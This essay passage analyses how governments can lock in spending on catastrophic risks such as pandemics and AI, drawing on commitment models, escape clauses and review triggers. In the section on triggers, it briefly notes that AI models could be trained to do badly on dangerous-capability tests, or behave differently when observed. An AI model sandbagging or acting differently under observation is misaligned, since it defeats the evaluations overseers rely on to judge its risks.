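Legal form explains less here than Lewis's results would suggest. Statutes created the pandemic office and both commissions that later lost their independence or disappeared. The asteroid search and the pandemic office both depend on a yearly vote in Congress, so the source of money does not explain the difference between them either. The clearest difference is that people whose jobs and research depend on the search defend it, and no party wants to end it. Nine well-known cases are too few to establish this as a general pattern, though it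 fits what Berry and colleagues find about programmes that outlive their first decade.

Only two of the nine, the Israeli commission and the AI order, came to a legal end. More often, governments left the law in place but weakened what it produced. They can leave posts unfilled, as at the pandemic office, or change a body's mission, as with the AI institute. They can also decline to spend money that Congress has approved. In April 2025 FEMA announced the end of a grant programme that helped communities prepare for floods and other disasters, and that December a federal judge ruled the decision unlawful. Courts can sometimes reverse a refusal to spend, but by then projects have lost months and staff may have left.

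Each kind of failure needs a different test. A clause against repeal would not have helped the pandemic office. A law could instead require the administration to publish, every quarter, the number of filled posts and the money spent. It could also name an acting director automatically when the director's post falls vacant. These provisions would make neglect harder to hide, though an acting director could still neglect the job.

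### Policies that would have lasted anyway

These comparisons don't separate the effect of a programme's design from the effect of support it already had. The asteroid search may have lasted because it was popular from the start, in which case its legal form and its place inside NASA contributed little. Lewis's results have the same problem, because Congress may write statutes mainly for agencies that already have strong support. If so, a catastrophe office would gain less from a statute than the halved hazard rate implies.

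Zach Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* gets around this by comparing state policies that American voters narrowly approved with others they narrowly rejected. It covers more than 800 policies that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold in referendums since 1900. Policies on either side of the threshold were about equally popular, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the vote itself. A century later, just under 80% of the approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the rejected ones.

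This is encouraging for anyone trying to pass a spending rule, but catastrophe budgets differ from most of these policies. Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation is that people stop paying attention after a referendum, so the result stays in place. Policies that directly affected more people or had received more news coverage persisted less, as did taxes, which legislators can easily raise or lower. Inattention protects a ban or a legal duty, but it doesn't get a yearly budget approved or a vacant post filled. Inattention after a pandemic can therefore preserve a statute while leaving the office it created empty.

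## How much room later governments should keep

A commitment that lasts for decades may rest on knowledge that has gone out of date. The antiviral medicine that California planned to buy in 2006 was for flu and would have done nothing against covid. If the law had fixed what to buy, a government that followed it would still have been renewing flu drugs in 2020 while its hospitals ran short of masks. A tighter rule makes such errors more likely, but a looser one lets a government pass off neglect as a response to new evidence.

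### What a government knows and what it wants

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, model this trade-off with a person who decides today how freely they may spend later. They will later learn how much they need the money, which nobody else can check, but they will also be tempted to overspend. They should therefore rule out some choices and keep others. If they faced no temptation, they should leave every choice open, and if they could learn nothing new, they should fix their spending now.

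The best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. Suppose the person's need to spend is at most 1.2 times its average, and temptation makes them spend as if it were a quarter greater than it is. Once their real need passes 0.96 times the average, they spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify, so forbidding that spending does no harm. The best limit is slightly stricter than this, and it tightens as temptation grows. If greater needs do not become rare too abruptly, the best rule is a minimum level of saving with complete freedom above it.

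Amador and colleagues apply the result to governments that value public spending more than their citizens do, and recommend a spending cap. Governments usually value spending on catastrophic risk less than their citizens do, so the same reasoning supports a minimum budget, with freedom to spend more. A country that might elect either kind of government would need both a minimum and a cap.

The trade-off between commitment and flexibility exists only because outsiders cannot check how much the person needs to spend. If they could, a contract could state the right spending for each case. Much of the evidence about pandemics and AI is public, or could be made public. The better outsiders can estimate the risk, the less flexibility a government has to give up to make a credible commitment.

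### Paying to leave

A minimum budget works well if the risk rises, because the government can still spend more, but it wastes money if the risk falls. An *escape clause* lets a government depart from a rule if it accepts a known penalty. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, describes a version she first modelled in 1992. A government appoints an independent central banker and can overrule them, but doing so damages it politically. The damage outweighs the benefit except in an extreme crisis, when the banker changes policy just enough to avoid being overruled.

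An example with invented figures compares an escape clause with the alternatives. A threat has a 75% chance of staying high, in which case the country should spend $70 billion a year, and a 25% chance of fading, perhaps because of a new vaccine, in which case $30 billion is enough. The government always wants to spend $20 billion less than it should. The public's loss is the square of the gap, measured in tens of billions of dollars, between actual and ideal spending. The government's loss is calculated the same way, but using the budget it wants instead of the ideal one.

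| Arrangement | Spending if the risk is high | Spending if the risk is low | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed budget | $60 billion | $60 billion | 3 |
| Full discretion | $50 billion | $10 billion | 4 |
| $70 billion rule with an escape penalty of 5 | $70 billion | $10 billion | 1 |

Under the escape clause, a government that leaves the rule faces a penalty of 5. When the risk is high, it would gain 4 by cutting the budget to $50 billion, so it keeps to the rule. When the risk is low, it would gain 36 by cutting to $10 billion, so it accepts the penalty and leaves.

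The result depends on who bears the penalty. If ministers lose only popularity, the public's average loss stays at 1. If the public loses as much from the penalty as ministers do, for instance because the state has to compensate suppliers, the public's average loss rises to 2.25. With a penalty of 10 it would be 3.5, more than under the fixed budget. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, similarly concludes that the penalty has to fall on the policymaker, not on the rest of society.

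Legislators could sometimes do without a penalty by allowing only two budgets, $70 billion and $30 billion. A government that wants $50 billion when the risk is high would dislike both equally, so a slight nudge would make it choose $70 billion. When the risk is low, it would choose $30 billion. Amador and colleagues prove that an ideal outcome like this is possible if the temptation to underspend is small compared with the difference between the two cases. A government that wanted to spend $30 billion less than it should would choose the smaller budget in both cases. They also concluded that the best rule for two cases never needs a wasteful penalty, but Ambrus and Egorov (2013) showed in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* that it sometimes does.

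An escape clause does not work for a government that sees no value in the programme. Such a government wants to spend nothing, so it gains 49 by leaving whether the risk is high or low. A penalty large enough to keep it in the commitment would also keep it there after the threat had gone, as with exit fees in contracts. Escape clauses are therefore a better remedy for time inconsistency than for changes of government.

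### Who judges the excuse

In Lohmann's account, the penalty comes from an audience that notices when a government breaks its commitment. Voters can remove a government but few of them will follow a technical explanation, while specialists can judge an excuse but have little power to punish. Germany's central bank announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. Its reputation did not suffer, because it explained each miss to specialists who understood the reasons. A French government that devalued the franc against the German mark could not expect voters to be as forgiving, even when German reunification had given it a good reason to devalue.

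A catastrophe rule would need the attention of both experts and voters. Independent experts could judge whether a government's departure from the rule was justified. If they decided it was not, a minister could have to defend it in parliament, where voters might notice.

Lohmann also recommends a planned breaking point (German *Sollbruchstelle*), a part that engineers design to break first to protect the rest of the machine. In a catastrophe rule, single programmes could be the breaking points. For example, a government under pressure could suspend a vaccine contract without abolishing the body that estimates the risks.

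Escape clauses can also make matters worse. Obstfeld shows that if workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raises unemployment and makes devaluation more tempting. The country can end up worse off than if it had fixed its exchange rate irrevocably. Vaccine makers who expected a government to use its escape clause might similarly charge more or refuse to build factories, which would strengthen the case for cancelling the programme.

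Removing the clause has a drawback too. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) points out that a stronger commitment carries a heavier penalty when broken, which is a main reason why policymakers avoid making one. Governments may therefore never adopt a very strict rule. *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers* adds that even a determined government may break its word in bad times, so outsiders should consider the state of the economy as well as the government's character. A rule that allowed a limited cut in catastrophe spending during a recession might survive better than one that allowed none.

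### What to fix and what to let change

The commitment needs to protect the parts of the CBA-plus-AWTP rule that a government could change without new evidence. These include the test itself and the duty to publish the risk estimates, the measures that pass and the budget shortfall. The rule should also fix who sets the VSL and the discount rate and how often they must update them, but not the values themselves. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Environmental Protection Agency put its central VSL at about $12.2 million for 2021, after adjusting for inflation and income growth. A figure fixed in law would become increasingly outdated as incomes grew. The rule should keep the wording of the AWTP survey the same but let the results change.

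Later governments should be free to revise the risk estimates, the expected effect of each measure and the list of measures. Better protective equipment might make part of a stockpile unnecessary, and a new method of making pathogens might make monitoring more valuable. Legislators could still require reasons for each change, so that a minister who removed a measure had to show which estimate had changed.

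Estimates of AI progress can change a lot within one term of government. Shulman and Thornley cite an exercise in which forecasters predicted in August 2021 how well AI systems would do on four tests by June 2022. Two of the four results fell outside the combined forecast's 90% range. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. When the same research group repeated the survey in 2023, the date was 2047.

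Such changes can greatly alter the budget. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would give up at least 10% of consumption to remove two AI risks of 1% each, but 70% or more to remove a 10% risk.

### Review dates, triggers and new estimates

A fixed review date is the simplest way to update a rule. Canada, for example, reviews its inflation target every five years. But an estimate about AI could be badly out of date long before a five-year review. A government can also influence the result by choosing the reviewers or delaying their report. If the rule expires unless parliament renews it, a hostile government can end it by doing nothing. If the rule continues automatically, the government can ignore the review.

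A *trigger* takes effect as soon as a measured danger appears. Money might flow from a reserve when sewage monitoring finds the same new pathogen in several cities, or when an AI model passes a test of its ability to help make a biological weapon. This is much faster than a review, but a government can avoid setting off the trigger by closing monitoring stations or choosing an unreachable threshold. An agency that wants the money has an incentive to set it off. AI companies could train their models to do badly on the test, and the models may behave differently when tested. Shulman and Thornley mention computer programs that avoided a penalty for reproducing by acting differently under observation. Treating missing data as a warning is a partial safeguard, because closing the stations would then release the money.

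An independent panel that re-estimates the risk every year can respond to evidence that nobody thought to build into a trigger. It would answer the same questions each time and publish each member's forecast. A government might still appoint sympathetic forecasters or withhold secret intelligence from the panel, and forecasters who want more spending might exaggerate the risk. Staggered terms would slow a government's efforts to fill the panel with sympathetic members. Averaging three years of estimates would limit the damage from one bad panel, but it would delay the response to new evidence. If the estimate of AI risk jumped from 5% to 16%, the average would rise only to about 9% in the first year.

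These approaches work best on different parts of the rule. Yearly estimates suit the main budget, and triggers suit an emergency reserve. Reviews are too slow for updating risk estimates but suit the estimation method, which should change rarely.

### Binding people who never agreed

Even a well-designed rule limits people who had no say in it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". He calculated from life expectancy tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead within 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time. Madison replied that some projects also benefit later generations, who may fairly share the debts incurred for them. He also feared that expiring laws would leave property and government in constant doubt.

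Jefferson's principle can also support a catastrophe rule, because usufruct is the right to use something without using it up. A generation that fails to prevent an avoidable catastrophe takes far more choices away from its successors than a spending rule would. But this argument supports protection in general, and the next government may sincerely believe that another policy protects people better.

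The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron develops that problem in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He imagines a woman who decides in favour of religious faith, locks up the theology books that fed her doubts and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it. Months later, her doubts come back and she asks for the key. A friend who refuses is taking one side of a real disagreement, whereas Ulysses' crew only protect him from a passing madness. Waldron thinks most constitutional limits resemble the locked library. A government that cuts pandemic spending may be short-sighted, like Ulysses hearing the Sirens, or may honestly disagree about the risk. Elster's later view that constitution-makers often aim to bind others strengthens the objection, because they cannot defend such limits as self-control.

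Stephen Holmes replied to this kind of objection in a 1988 essay, *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, by comparing constitutional rules to grammar, which limits what speakers can do but also lets them communicate. If every generation first had to settle how to hold elections, it could decide little else. This is a good defence of the duty to publish risk estimates, which helps later majorities judge for themselves, but a weaker defence of a minimum budget, which takes a decision away from them. In Cargill and John's collection, John and MacAskill propose research institutions within government and "posterity impact assessments" of how policies affect future generations. Both reforms would also inform governments without binding them.

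A further defence of a spending rule is that, unlike most constitutional limits, it would not bind citizens to an earlier generation's priorities. The rule is based on what citizens would pay, so the required budget changes when their views do. If people come to care less about future generations, their altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP) falls, and so does the money for refuges.

This is true of the amount, provided that officials keep measuring what people would pay, but not of the test itself. Suppose a measure costs each of three citizens $20. One would pay $100 and the other two would pay $5 each. The measure passes the test because the total of $110 exceeds the $60 cost, but two of the three would vote against it. Richer people can also offer more, so their preferences count for more than they would in an election. Citizens may come to reject this way of deciding, and officials would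 not learn that from new surveys of willingness to pay.

Later governments should therefore still be able to repeal the rule. In Britain and the United States, later majorities can usually repeal an ordinary statute, so the democratic objection applies mainly to constitutional clauses and very large exit penalties. A reasonable compromise would let a simple majority repeal the rule without the old majority's consent, provided it gave notice before an election. Danish parties give such notice when they leave an agreement.

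### When losses have no clear limit

Cost-benefit analysis may also be the wrong test to lock in. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that it can fail when nobody knows the odds of the worst outcomes. There is little evidence about events far outside past experience, so a probability estimate that reflects this uncertainty may fall only slowly as the events get worse, a pattern statisticians call a *fat tail*. Analysts usually assume instead that the probability falls fast enough for them to ignore everything beyond some point.

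For example, suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a 1% chance, a loss of $2 trillion has a 0.5% chance, and the chance keeps falling by half each time the loss doubles. Each possibility adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If the chance instead fell by three-quarters each time, the total would never exceed $20 billion. An analyst could hardly tell which pattern was right from a few observations of small losses.

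In Weitzman's model, extra money is also worth more as people get poorer. In the worst cases, a little extra consumption is worth so much that society should apparently sacrifice almost anything today to secure it. To get a finite answer, Weitzman has to add something like a value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole, and the result depends heavily on that number. His climate example combined 22 studies with a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. It gave a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude. Climate scientists have since narrowed the likely range of warming, but nobody has a comparable body of evidence for engineered pandemics or AI.

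Critics reply that the infinite result needs special assumptions, including very strong aversion to risk. It also cannot arise in Shulman and Thornley's main calculation, which multiplies a limited number of lives by a finite value. At their cautious VSL, even the death of every American would count as a loss of about $2.3 quadrillion. However, researchers usually measure the VSL for changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000. The package would reduce each American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000, which is fairly close, but the VSL is far less reliable for much larger changes.

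Shulman and Thornley also argue that the risk estimates do not have to be exact, because it is often sufficient to know that a risk exceeds some low value. This is a good argument for a minimum budget, but it does little to support the ceiling that is supposed to reassure the public, because it does not show when a government should stop spending.

A rival rule would not require probabilities. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, accept that scientists disagree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They argue that states must act anyway, under the right to life and the *precautionary principle*, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. This argument may support a duty to regulate, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend, because a government could claim to have met the duty with a token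 programme, and an advocate could use the same principle to demand almost any sum.

Weitzman would keep cost-benefit analysis but wants analysts to include extreme outcomes properly, and a spending rule could require this. It could make officials use the mean of the experts' risk estimates instead of the median, because the median barely changes if a minority expects disaster. Officials could also publish how the estimated benefit changes as they include increasingly extreme outcomes. They can use the result as usual if the benefit levels off, but if it keeps growing, the calculation cannot set a limit, and elected legislators would have to choose one openly.
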